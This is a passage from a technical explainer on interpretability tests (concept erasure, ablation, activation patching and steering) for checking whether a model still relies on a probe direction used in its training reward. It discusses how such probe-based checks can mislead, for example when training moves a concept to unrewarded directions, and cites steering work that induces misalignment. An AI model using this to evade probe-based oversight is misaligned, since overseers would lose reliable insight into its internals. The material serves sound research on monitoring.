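where μ is the overall average, δ the difference between the two class averages, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how the entries of h vary together. LEACE moves each activation along the difference of means, but uses a different direction, s, to decide how far.

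Suppose only the first of two entries differs between the classes on average, so that δ = (1, 0), and that the two entries also vary together for unrelated reasons, with variances of 2 and 1 and a covariance of 1. Then s = (1, −1), and the distance moved is the first entry's deviation from average minus the second's. LEACE leaves an activation that is 1 above average in both entries unchanged, because the equal rise in the second entry is evidence that the rise in the first is background variation. Mean projection would erase the first entry.

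A readout can still vary after LEACE, as long as the variation no longer separates the class averages. LEACE tests whether the model needs the concept in linear form, but testing whether it uses a particular rewarded direction still requires ablating that direction.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the BERT experiments with all three methods. Each entry gives word accuracy after erasure, then after removing the same number of random directions. Accuracy before any removal was 94.1%.

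| Method | Dependency labels | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7 / 4.7 | 14.6 / 4.9 | 73.0 / 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 / 94.0 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 86.9 / 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 / 93.7 | 71.0 / 94.0 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

INLP failed the control for two of the three properties because removing random directions did more harm than INLP's erasure. Mean projection and LEACE passed it for all three. They removed 41, 45 and 12 directions for the three properties, while INLP removed 779, 765 and 240. Restoring the dependency labels brought accuracy back to about 97% after mean projection or LEACE, but only to 87% after INLP.

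INLP's failure is partly due to the random control it was compared with. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues hid the target words, INLP collected 738 directions for dependency labels, but these overlapped so much that removing them lowered the rank of the activations by only 425. Random directions hardly overlap, so removing the same number of them was a much larger intervention. The activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.50 with the originals after INLP, compared with 0.19 after random removal. The numbers also come from single runs, and the original study had found a clear effect for fine part of speech where the repetition found none. These problems don't affect the advantage of the smaller erasures, because their random controls did almost no damage.

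The size of the measured effect also depends on the ablation method. Erasing coarse part-of-speech information reduced performance by 21 points with INLP, 7 with mean projection and 4 with LEACE. Results from before and after training are therefore comparable only if they come from the same method.

### Does ablation show what a model needs?

An accurate readout shows only a correlation. Steering shows that a push along w can change the output, but a strong push may do this even if the model never ordinarily relies on w. Ablation seems to test necessity, because it removes something the model had. Researchers commonly take a large drop in performance as evidence that the model needs what the probe read, and a drop near zero as evidence that it doesn't.

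Jiang argues that neither inference is sound when the ablation removes only the probe's direction. The experiments used small transformers and recurrent networks such as Mamba, trained on tasks whose correct internal state is known. The model tracks whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even in Parity, the order of three objects through a series of rearrangements in S₃, and the number of open brackets in Dyck.

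The argument depends on the refit check, which trains a new probe on the activations collected after ablating the direction. If the ablation had removed the concept, the new probe should fail. In a Dyck transformer, probe accuracy was 1.000 both before ablation and after refitting. In a Parity Mamba, it went from 0.987 to 0.988. In 58 of 60 trained networks, the refitted accuracy was within 0.02 of the original. As in the two-coordinate example, the concept could still be read from another direction.

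Jiang then erased the concept with INLP and measured the relative drop,

(clean accuracy − ablated accuracy) / (clean accuracy − chance),

which is 1 when the model is reduced to guessing. In nine of the ten combinations of network type and task for Parity and S₃, this drop was between 0.78 and 0.98. Random subspaces of the same dimension cost at most 0.039. Ablating the single probe direction had cost between 0 and 4.9%. A representation that looked idle under the usual test turned out to carry most of the task.

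The contrast is probably weaker than that. An appendix comparing the probe direction with random directions of similar variance gives one-direction drops on Parity of 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer, which contradict the 4.9% ceiling. Erasure was also incomplete in seven of the ten combinations, where the procedure reached its limit of 100 of the layer's 128 directions before probe accuracy fell to chance. The Parity LSTM, a recurrent network, lost 0.97 of its relative accuracy while a new probe could still predict the answer 86% of the time, so a loss of all linear access to the concept can't explain that drop.

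In one Parity Mamba, erasing 23 directions was enough to reduce new probes to chance, but the model still solved the task. The erasure was at the last layer, so later layers could not have recomputed the answer. The model must have used information that linear probes missed, perhaps a difference in the overall size of the activations.

Jiang's directions in *Refit the Probe: Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test* came from logistic regression, which matters more than the title suggests. Because parity is a yes-or-no concept, the theorem in *LEACE* implies that projecting out the difference of means at the same layer would have made the class averages equal and left a refitted linear probe with nothing to learn. In the two-coordinate example, projecting out the probe's direction leaves the second copy in place, while projecting out the difference of means removes both. One direction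 can therefore erase a binary concept linearly, but a probe's direction usually won't, and neither will a difference of means computed before training if training has since moved the averages.

A difference of means also includes everything else that differs between the two groups. Suppose the harmful requests are also longer than the harmless ones. If harmfulness is the first entry of the activation and length the second, the difference might be (1, 3). Ablating it turns a short harmful request at (1, 0) into (0.9, −0.3). The harmfulness entry has barely changed, so a model that refuses based on that entry will keep refusing, and the test will return a null result even though the model uses harmfulness. A long harmless request at (0, 1) becomes (−0.3, 0.1), so the ablation changes its harmfulness entry only because of its length. Matching the two groups for length before computing w prevents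 this.

A refit check can mislead if it reports only AUC. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still separate two groups by AUC when their averages are equal. For example, suppose that after an erasure four true statements score −1, −1, −1 and 3, and four false ones all score 0. Both groups average 0, but the false statement scores higher in 12 of the 16 pairs, so the AUC is 0.25, or 0.75 with the sign reversed. Reporting the refitted probe's loss as well as its AUC would show whether it has found something it can be trained on.

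### Controls for size, place and layer

Removing any large part of an activation does damage, so an ablation result needs a matched random control, and the match has to include the number of directions. In Jiang's Dyck transformer, erasing 32 directions reduced relative accuracy by 0.83, while erasing 32 random ones reduced it by 0.04. Erasing 100 directions reduced it by 0.93, but erasing 100 random ones reduced it by 0.59. The larger erasure is therefore much weaker evidence that the chosen directions matter, even though it reduced accuracy slightly more.

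A random direction is too weak a control for ablating a single direction. In a model with 2,304 entries per activation, it typically picks up about 1/48 of the activation's length, or 2%, so removing it rarely does anything. A better control has the same variance as the direction under test. Jiang drew 10,000 random directions, kept the 200 whose variance was closest to the probe direction's, and ablated each one. The relative drop was never above 0.004, so where ablating a probe direction did harm, the amount of variance removed was not the reason.

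The opposite problem is a direction that carries hardly any variance. Probes often train on standardized activations, with each entry divided by its standard deviation. Converting the probe's weights back to the original scale divides them by the same standard deviations, which inflates the weights on entries that barely vary. In a pretrained Mamba fine-tuned on Parity, the resulting direction had about as much variance as a random one. Ablating it lowered performance by 0.02%, which isn't evidence either way about whether the model used the concept. Jiang doesn't interpret a one-direction ablation unless the direction has at least three times the variance of a random one.

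The probe and the ablation must also act on the same vector, but software libraries expose activations inconsistently. A Mamba block returns its own output and the running sum separately, so code that saves only the running sum misses that block's output. The discrepancy was 31% of the vector's length in the middle of the network and over 90% at either end. For Pythia models, a standard library returns the last layer's activations after normalization, while an ablation at that layer edits them before normalization. A test of a rewarded direction should therefore edit the same vector that the reward code read, at the same token positions.

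The layer also matters, and probe accuracy is a poor way to choose it. In Pythia-160M trained on Dyck, the best probe was at layer 11, where ablating its direction caused a 19% drop, but the largest drop, 30%, came at layer 7. In Mamba-130M, the best probe was at layer 23, where ablation caused a drop of under 1%, compared with 46% at layer 19. Someone who tested only layer 23 would have concluded that the direction hardly mattered. Each figure is an average of four training runs, and results varied considerably between runs, but the layer with the best probe differed from the layer with the largest drop in every pretrained model tested on Dyck.

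### When later layers make up for the loss

Ablation can also understate a component's contribution because later layers can compensate for its removal. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed one attention layer at a time from a 7-billion-parameter model while it completed 1,209 factual prompts. They compared the layer's direct contribution to the logit of the model's preferred word with the drop in that logit after removal. A later attention layer often contributed more than before, and late MLP layers that had been lowering the logit lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the network, these changes offset about 70% of the lost direct contribution.

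Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, also found that networks partly compensate when they removed single attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, in several model families. If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct word's logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up the other 0.3. The amount varied widely from word to word, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

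Some of this repair is an accident of normalization. Removing a component usually makes the activation shorter, and the final normalization then divides by a smaller number, S′ instead of S, which amplifies everything that is left. The logit changes by

(S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the component's contribution.

If an ablation removes a contribution of 0.5 from a logit of 15 and the scale increases by 2%, the logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so rescaling hides more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda attribute roughly 30% of a head's direct effect to this mechanism, but they warn that the figure is only a rough guide. They recommend holding the normalization factor fixed during an ablation, or at least avoiding zero ablation, which disturbs it most. Rescaling matters less when ablating a single concept direction, since the 0.1% change in scale calculated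 earlier would add only 0.015 to the logit in this example.

The rest has two possible explanations, with different consequences for a test of causal role. A backup might switch on only when the original component is missing, or a later component might always oppose the original in proportion to its strength, so that removing the original also removes the opposition. A single ablation can't distinguish these, so Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength of the intervention in four models that judged statements true or false. One or two neurons in each model accounted for slightly more than half of the preference for the correct verdict. Of 81 downstream units chosen because their weights promote or suppress truth-related words, 68 responded roughly linearly to these neurons, and 52 of those opposed them. Lines fitted at three intervention strengths predicted the responses at strengths in between,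 with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the effect in these models.

Standing opposition is no reason to distrust an ablation of a rewarded direction. If a component adds 1 to a logit and a later layer always cancels 0.7 of it, removing the component lowers the logit by 0.3, and that is the component's causal effect. Training might even weaken a rewarded direction's effect by strengthening the opposition while leaving the direction's own contribution unchanged. A backup that switches on after the ablation would be a real source of error, because it would hide the model's normal dependence on the direction. The evidence from Ahmad and colleagues favors standing opposition, but it covers only one task with a one-word answer. All three studies of repair also removed attention layers, heads or neurons rather than directions. The nearest evidence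 for concept directions is BERT's recovery of erased grammatical information.

One remedy is to erase the concept at every layer, so that no later layer can write it back. *LEACE* does this from the first layer to the last, fitting each erasure on activations already altered by the earlier ones. Erasing part of speech throughout LLaMA-7B raised the model's prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while random erasure left it at 0.69. A cruder method called SAL raised it to 3.24, which is worse than guessing words by their overall frequency. Intervening at every layer also multiplies side effects, so the method has to be precise.

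### What a null result and a large drop permit

Jiang's objection and the case for ablation mostly concern different claims. The two-coordinate model, with z = 2[a·h₁ + (1 − a)·h₂], shows how they differ. Ablating h₁ changes the logit to 2(1 − a)c on ordinary inputs.

| Causal share a | Correct answers before | After ablating h₁ | After erasing both copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 50% | 50% |
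| 0.5 | 88% | 73% | 50% |
| 0 | 88% | 88% | 50% |

After h₁ is ablated, a refitted probe can still decode the concept perfectly from h₂ in all three rows. The ablation therefore can't show whether the model depends on the concept, which it does in every row. The conclusion about the direction still holds, because the middle column tracks *a* correctly. A developer can use one-direction ablation to test whether a rewarded direction still drives behavior, even when the refit check shows that the concept is still present.

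If ablation causes a large drop that exceeds the drop from variance-matched controls and goes the way we would expect from the concept, we can conclude that the model's behavior depends on the component along w at that layer. The concept may not be the reason, because the component may also carry information about length, topic or tone. With zero ablation, some of the effect may also come from pushing activations to values they never normally take. Restoring the correct labels, as in amnesic probing, or repeating the test on groups matched for the suspected property can help narrow down the cause.

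A null result shows only that removing this component, at this layer and dose, did not noticeably change the measured behavior. The model may rely on a second copy of the component, a later layer may have compensated, the component may have been too small to matter, or a different layer may be the important one. If the same ablation had a clear effect before training, most of these explanations become less likely, because the model would have had to change in these ways during training.

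Erasing the whole concept then helps distinguish two outcomes of that training. If ablating w no longer impairs the behavior but erasing the concept still ruins it, and matched random removal doesn't, the model probably still uses the concept but has shifted to relying on directions that the reward didn't measure. If erasure doesn't impair the behavior either, the behavior may no longer depend on the concept, or it may depend on a nonlinear trace of it, as the Parity Mamba's behavior did.

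## Patching: exchanging the component along the direction

Patching replaces the component along w with a value that the model computed on another input, so nobody has to choose between zero and the mean. The researcher runs a source input and a target input that differ in the concept, then runs the target again with

h′ = h + (w·h_source − w·h)w.

Patching gives the target the source's readout and leaves everything perpendicular to w unchanged. In the toy model with w = (0.6, 0.8), suppose the target is a false statement at (2, 0), with a readout of 1.2, and the source is a true one at (4, 5), with a readout of 6.4. The patch adds 5.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.12, 4.16) to the target and produces (5.12, 4.16), whose readout is 6.4. If the later layers use this direction, the model's answer should move toward "true". On the dose scale of Ahmad and colleagues, the dose is −1 for every pair, whereas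 under ablation it varied between pairs.

### Building the pairs and scoring the result

The two inputs should differ in the concept and as little else as possible, because the patch also transfers any other difference that affects the readout. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, used sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone. GPT-2 Small normally completes them with "Mary", the name that appears only once. The sentences in each pair differed only in the order of the names in the opening clause. Ready-made pairs often differ in more than the concept. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, point out that the singular-plural pairs in CausalGym, a common benchmark, also change the noun itself, for example from "minister" to "senators". They built versions that change only the number.

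The patch must also cover every position that carries the concept. In a movie review where both an adjective and a verb expressed the sentiment, Tanyel and Ayvaz patched only one of these words in an early layer. The answer moved about half as far as when they patched the whole layer, because the other word still carried the original sentiment. If a reward averaged the readout over a whole reply, the patch should cover the whole reply, which requires the two texts to line up token by token.

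The usual score is the share of the gap between the two inputs that the patch recovers:

r = (z_patched − z_target) / (z_source − z_target),

where z is a logit, or the difference between the logits of two answers. In the two-coordinate model, a false target and a true source have logits of −2 and 2. Patching h₁ gives the activation (1, −1), so

z = 2[a − (1 − a)] = 4a − 2, and r = (4a − 2 + 2)/4 = a.

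The score equals the causal share, including its sign. At a = −0.5, the answer moves away from the source by half the gap.

Some researchers instead measure interchange intervention accuracy, which is how often the patched model gives the answer that the source's value implies. In the two-coordinate model, the preferred answer flips only if a is above 0.5, so this measure would miss a fall from 1 to 0.6. The logit score would detect that fall, but it can also make a very small change look large. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, note that lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 takes a model halfway to a tie without changing its answer. The logit score is better for detecting a partial loss, provided the gap between source and target is wide to begin with.

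Each pair should also be patched in both directions. Suppose a model answers "true" only when both copies of the concept are positive, so that z = 2 × min(h₁, h₂). Patching h₁ from a true statement into a false one changes nothing, but patching it from a false statement into a true one reverses the answer. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, prove for idealized connections that patching one component at a time can miss such interactions. They recommend changing one component and then measuring the other's effect again. The interaction was small in the part of GPT-2 Small that picks the name, where changing an earlier attention head altered a later head's effect by a median of 2.62%.

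### Patching the whole activation

A researcher can also replace the entire activation, setting h′ = h_source. In the two-coordinate model this gives r = 1 for every a, because it replaces both copies. A high score shows that information at this location determines the answer, but not which direction carries it.

Jiang ran this test on Mamba-130M after fine-tuning it on Parity, using 200 pairs of sequences whose correct answers differed at a position in the middle. The patch replaced only the activation at that position, just before the final layer. It recovered an average of 97.5% of the logit gap across four training runs. On the same task, ablating a single probe direction barely hurt performance at any layer.

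These results are compatible because the patch replaced all 768 dimensions of the activation, while the ablation removed only one and left any copies of the information in other directions intact. Erasing 256 directions in one of the last two layers reduced the model's relative accuracy on Parity by 89%, compared with 1% for random directions. The model's answer therefore depended on information spread over many directions in the activation.

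The 97.5% is also unsurprising, because the patch was made only one layer before the point where recovery must be 100%. After the last layer, only the final normalization and the output matrix still act on the activation, so a patch there recovers exactly 100% by construction, as Jiang confirmed. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that a whole-activation patch has the same effect as exchanging the entire input if every path to the output passes through the patched place. For a rewarded direction, the whole-activation patch is mainly useful as a reference value for the one-direction patch.

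### A patch that works for the wrong reason

Patching can also report a causal role where the concept has none. Let the activation be h = (x, 0), with x = +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. Nothing later in the network reads x. The output equals the second coordinate, which is 0 on every ordinary input. Now patch along w = (1, 1)/√2, whose readout x/√2 tracks the concept perfectly. The target (−1, 0) has a readout of −0.71 and the source (1, 0) has 0.71, so the patch adds √2 × w = (1, 1) and gives

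h′ = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).

The output rises from 0 to 1, although x had no influence on it before the patch. The readouts differed only because of the first coordinate, but the patch spread that difference over both coordinates. Makelov and colleagues call the first coordinate disconnected and the second dormant. In their own version, a third coordinate also holds x and passes it to the output, with h = (x, 0, x) and an output of 2h₂ + h₃. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 then makes the output equal the source's, which gives a perfect score of 1.

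A direction like this is most likely to appear when someone searches for directions that patch well. Distributed alignment search (DAS) does this by keeping the model's weights fixed and adjusting w by gradient descent until the patched model gives the answer that the source's value implies. It can also learn several directions at once. Makelov and colleagues used DAS on the name task at two places in GPT-2 Small, inside the MLP of layer 8 and in the residual stream just after it. They then split each learned direction into a part that affects the output of later weights and a part that doesn't. In the table, 100% means the patch brought the model to a tie between the two names, and 200% would be a full reversal.

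| Patched component | Inside the MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part that later weights read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only the part that they ignore | 0% | 13.9% |

The MLP's output matrix maps 3,072 numbers to 768, so at least 2,304 of its input dimensions are disconnected from the output. In the residual stream, every direction could be read by at least one later attention head, so the ignored part of the direction there was defined using only the three heads known to copy the name. Removing the ignored part eliminated most of the MLP direction's effect but almost none of the residual-stream direction's. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. This is good evidence that a successful patch inside an MLP need not reflect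 anything the network has learned.

### Is it an illusion?

Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" and argue that directions everyone accepts also fail the component test. In the three-coordinate model, the uncontroversial direction is (0, 0, 1). The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the part of this direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and the remainder, which has no effect on it, is (0, −0.4, 0.8). When Wu and colleagues patched only the first part from x = 5 into x = 1, the output rose from 1 to 1.8, which is 20% of the rise to 5 that patching the whole direction produces.

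That figure depends on leaving the part at its reduced length of 0.45. If the part is rescaled to length one, as the patching formula requires, patching along it raises the output to 5 and keeps the whole effect. But the illusory direction then passes the test too, because a network with one output reads only one direction, and the part it reads of either direction lies along (0, 2, 1). So the test can't separate good directions from bad ones in this toy model. In GPT-2's MLP, the weights read up to 768 dimensions, so the parts they read of two directions can point different ways, which could let the test separate them.

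The experimental evidence is also in dispute. The MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a failure to find anything. In their rerun, a direction in the residual stream flipped 70%. They also object to a factual recall experiment in which each direction was learned from a single pair of facts, since such a direction would probably not work on other facts. In the original paper, Makelov and colleagues had already argued against relying on flips, because several components often share a signal and one of them can matter without flipping the answer by itself. They also conceded that the MLP might contain two directions that both carry the name order and cancel out, but considered this unlikely.

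Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that if you split an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching the parts add up, to first order, to the effect of patching the whole. In the two-coordinate example, patching along (1, 1)/√2 changes the output by +1 and patching along (1, −1)/√2 changes it by −1. These sum to 0, which is also the effect of patching the whole activation. Patching a direction can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole activation only if patching the rest of the activation has the opposite effect.

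Directions learned with DAS had a significantly larger effect than the whole-activation patch at 16,489 of 18,221 locations across six models. Much of the excess comes from the training objective, which usually keeps rewarding larger effects. At the last activation before the output, the learned directions typically moved the answer 1.6 to 3 times as far as exchanging the entire input did, depending on the model. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the directions to match the effect of that exchange, their effect deviated from it by a median of 3%.

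A rewarded direction is less exposed to this problem because it is fixed before the test, so nobody has optimized it to patch well. A difference of means is also protected because its average patching effect equals that of the whole-activation patch, to first order, as long as the output depends on the same single direction in every pair. In the example above, the difference of means is (1, 0), and patching along it correctly changes nothing. A probe's direction is riskier if the probe was trained on standardized activations, because converting its weights back to the original scale inflates those on coordinates that barely vary, such as dormant ones.

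### Testing the components separately

Patching the components of w one at a time, each rescaled to length one, avoids this problem. In the two-coordinate example, patching (1, 0) changes only a coordinate that no later computation uses, and patching (0, 1) replaces 0 with 0. Neither patch affects the output, so the effect of patching the combined direction came from combining the two components.

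The researcher has to choose the split, because a real model's coordinates aren't labeled. Inside an MLP, the output matrix provides one. In the residual stream, the researcher needs some idea of which later heads or layers use the concept, and a poor guess can put a useful component on the wrong side. Patching the whole activation at the same layer and positions is a helpful second check because it needs no split. If it has no effect while the patch along w has a clear one, the patch along w has probably activated a dormant pathway. Two signals that the model uses could also cancel in the whole-activation patch, but the concept would still have no net effect on the output through that layer and those positions.

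Tanyel and Ayvaz also patch the location together with one other part of the sentence, in case the location's effect depends on context. They use whichever effect is larger as the reference. The learned directions still had a significantly larger effect than this stricter reference at 15,998 locations.

### Activations that no input produces

The patched activation (0, 1) never occurs on an ordinary input, but rejecting every patch that creates an unnatural activation would rule out too many patches. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* with activations that fill a circle of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, at a distance of 1.41 from the center. Some exchanges will produce unnatural activations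 unless the natural ones fill a box aligned with the coordinates.

When a model holds two copies of a concept, the test requires unnatural activations. Patching h₁ alone gives (1, −1), a disagreement between the copies that ordinary inputs never produce, and only this disagreement shows which copy the model uses. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) justifies its patches partly by choosing subspaces that share little information, so that values from different inputs combine naturally. This justification doesn't apply to tests for a switch between redundant copies, because the copies share all their information.

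Grant and colleagues consider an unnatural activation harmless to many claims if its difference from natural activations doesn't affect the later layers, and harmful if it switches on a unit that is off for ordinary inputs. Their example is a network that answers "A" if at least one of three hidden units is on. Class A has the activations (h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄) = (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B has (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). One of the hidden units switches on only if h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ is above 0, so it is off for all four. Adding the difference between the class means (A minus B), which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to (0, 0, 1, 0) raises this sum to 0.5. The answer changes to "A", but only because this switches on the unit that is always off for class A.

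The exchange formula avoids this false result because it doesn't overshoot the class-A readout. Along the difference of means, both class-A activations have a readout of 0.58. Adding the full difference to (0, 0, 1, 0) raises its readout from 0 to 0.87. Patching raises it only to 0.58, so the silent unit stays off and the answer remains "B". Patching the other class-B activation changes the answer to "A" through the two units that class A normally uses. A patched activation can still be unnatural even when its readout is natural.

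For learned directions, Grant and colleagues propose a training loss that pulls each patched activation toward the average of natural activations with the same values. On synthetic data, using this loss instead of the usual one reduced the distance between patched and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007 without lowering accuracy. A rewarded direction is not retrained, but a researcher can still report the same distance before and after the model's training. If the distance grows, a change in the patch's effect is harder to interpret.

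### What patching adds after training

The natural dose is patching's main advantage in a trained model. If training has changed the range of readouts, the patch uses the new range, whereas a fixed dose might now be far too large or too small. A shift common to all inputs cancels out, because the formula contains only the difference between two readouts. In the earlier example, every readout dropped by 3.9, which weakened zero ablation but would not have changed the effect of a patch.

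A change in the distance between the readouts doesn't cancel. If the patch has less effect only because training moved the readouts closer together, the direction has lost influence on ordinary inputs, but the cause is before the patched layer. Dividing the change in the logit by the change in the readout distinguishes this case from a weaker response in the later layers, at least when the response is roughly linear.

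Training could also turn an honest pass into a partly false one. Suppose the original model had h = (c, c, 0) and a logit of z = 2(h₂ + h₃), and the rewarded direction was w = (1, 1, 0)/√2. After training, the activation is (c, 0, c), so the concept reaches the answer through h₃ instead of h₂. The readout still separates true from false statements perfectly, and the answers are the same as before. These are the recovery scores for patching a true statement into a false one:

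| Patched component | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded direction w | 1 | 0.5 |
| h₁ alone | 0 | 0 |
| h₂ alone | 1 | 0 |
| Whole activation | 1 | 1 |

The patch along w works only because h₁ still varies and the later layers still read h₂, which no longer carries the concept. The result of 0.5 therefore wrongly suggests that half of the causal role survives. Comparing w with the whole activation would not reveal the error, since 0.5 is below 1. Only the separate patches show that the model has stopped using this direction to pass the concept on, even though pushing activations along it would still change the answer.

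## Steering: adding the direction at increasing strengths

Steering adds a chosen multiple of the direction to the activation while the model runs:

h′ = h + αw.

Because w has length one, the readout rises by exactly α. In the toy model with w = (0.6, 0.8), a dose of α = 2 moves the activation (3, 3) to (4.2, 4.6) and its readout from 4.2 to 6.2. Ablation and patching set the readout to a particular value, while steering shifts it by the same amount on every input and can be repeated at many positive and negative doses. That makes steering the most informative of the three tests about how a model responds to a direction. It is also the easiest to pass, because a large enough push along almost any direction changes the model's behavior in some way.

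### How large a dose is

The same value of α can be a slight push in one model and an enormous one in another. One way to make strengths comparable is to measure α in standard deviations of the readout over ordinary text. In the toy model, with equal numbers of true and false statements and little variation within each group, the standard deviation is about 2.5, so adding two standard deviations moves the readout of a false statement to where those of true statements normally lie.

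The other common unit for steering strength is a fraction of the activation's length. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, used h′ = h + a‖h‖w with values of a from 0.02 to 0.8. For Gemma, whose activations are far longer at the tested layer, they made every strength ten times smaller. In one set of experiments in Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the company's own tests, researchers could add up to roughly 0.1 of the average activation length while keeping odd outputs negligible.

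Expressing a dose as a fraction of the length can make it look smaller than it is. An arbitrary direction may normally hold only about 2% of the length, so a push of 10% is about five times the component already there. Reporting both units is therefore best, especially if training may have changed the spread of the readouts.

Steering strengths given only as multiples of a vector are even harder to compare, because vectors can differ in length. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) used an "autonomy" vector of length 10.6 and a "deference" vector of length 28.5, so the same multiple gave a push almost three times as large for deference. The model stayed coherent at three times the autonomy vector but collapsed at three times the deference vector. The paper concluded that coherence depends on the direction and not just the size of the push,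 but this comparison doesn't separate the two.

### The dose-response curve

Plotting behavior against α gives a dose-response curve. In the two-coordinate model, steering along the first coordinate turns the logit into

z = 2[a(h₁ + α) + (1 − a)h₂] = 2c + 2aα

on ordinary inputs. The curve is a straight line with a slope of 2a, so its slope gives the causal share directly:

| Causal share a | Change in z per unit of dose | Dose that takes a false statement from z = −2 to z = 2 | That dose as a multiple of the true-false gap in the readout |
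|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 20 | 10 |
| 0 | 0 | none | none |

A researcher who tries only α = 20 will reverse the answer in each of the first three rows and may conclude that all three models rely on the direction, missing the differences in slope that distinguish them.

Estimating the slope from doses of both signs, as [z(α) − z(−α)] / 2α, cancels out any general damage from steering that is the same in both directions. Suppose this damage lowers z by 0.1α² and the true slope a is 0. Doses of 1 and −1 then both lower z by 0.1, and the formula correctly gives a slope of zero. Comparing only the positive dose with the unsteered model would suggest a small negative effect.

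Real curves bend, partly because models choose among many words. If the logit of word i rises at a rate gᵢ as α increases, its probability pᵢ changes at the rate

dpᵢ/dα = pᵢ(gᵢ − ḡ),

where ḡ is the average rate over all words, weighted by their probabilities. A word gains probability only while its logit rises faster than average. As α grows, probability moves toward the words with the highest rates, which raises the average and eventually leaves most other words below it.

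Suppose that, before steering, a reply begins with "Sure", "However" or "Sorry" with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%. Suppose also that steering along a danger direction raises their logits by 0, 1 and 2 per unit of steering strength.

| Dose α | "Sure" | "However" | "Sorry" | Slope of the curve for "Sorry" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.02 |
| 1.25 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 0.14 |
| 2.25 | 34% | 32% | 34% | 0.34 |
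| 3.25 | 9% | 24% | 67% | 0.28 |
| 6 | 0% | 2% | 98% | 0.02 |

As steering strength increases, the probability of "However" rises, peaks and falls, even though the model responds to the direction in the same way throughout. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) proved that most words follow such a curve in a simplified model whose logits are linear in the activation. The total probability of the target concept's words rises along an S-shaped curve, and where each word peaks depends on the text so far. Experiments on eleven language models supported these predictions. A test that tracks one word can therefore show a decline while the total probability of the concept's words is still rising.

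The slope near zero may also understate how much the model relies on the direction. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) proposes that natural activations lie in separate regions, or basins, and that later layers pull a slightly displaced activation back into its own. If so, steering works by moving the activation over a boundary into another basin, and a very small dose would have almost no effect even if the model used the direction to tell true statements from false ones. The most useful doses are probably those between zero and the natural gap between the two groups, with enough of them to show whether the effect stays flat at first and then jumps.

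### Checking that the text stays coherent

Steering too strongly makes the text incoherent, which can be mistaken for a change in the behavior being tested. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports this in Qwen3.5-27B, steered toward misaligned answers in its first sixteen layers. At α = 1, all 313 replies were coherent and one counted as misaligned. The misaligned count rose to 27 at α = 2. Only 63 replies were coherent at α = 3, and only four at α = 5. The model produced few coherent misaligned replies at either end of the range, because weak steering hardly changed its answers and strong steering made them incoherent.

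*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested many personality traits and found that most first grew and then faded as steering strength increased, while coherence and relevance fell steadily. A few traits concerning format or style continued to benefit from stronger steering. Researchers usually have another language model grade coherence, and they should plot that grade beside the behavior at every strength. Analyzing only the coherent replies is less safe, because these may be the ones that steering affected least.

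*Why Steering Works* (2026) attributes the decline to activations leaving the region that ordinary text occupies, because later layers decode activations outside that region less reliably. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a steered activation almost never equals an activation that any prompt would produce. This result is less damaging to steering than it may sound, because it concerns only exact equality and applies to tiny pushes as well as huge ones. The test depends on how far a steered activation is from natural ones, and it can be very close to one without matching it exactly.

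### Why a large dose proves little

Even coherent text does not show that steering reproduced something the model does on its own. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested this in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* with prompts containing ten worked examples of a task, such as translating English words into Spanish. They shuffled the answers among the examples so the prompt no longer demonstrated the task. Adding a steering vector to the last token's activation at one layer restored much of the correct behavior.

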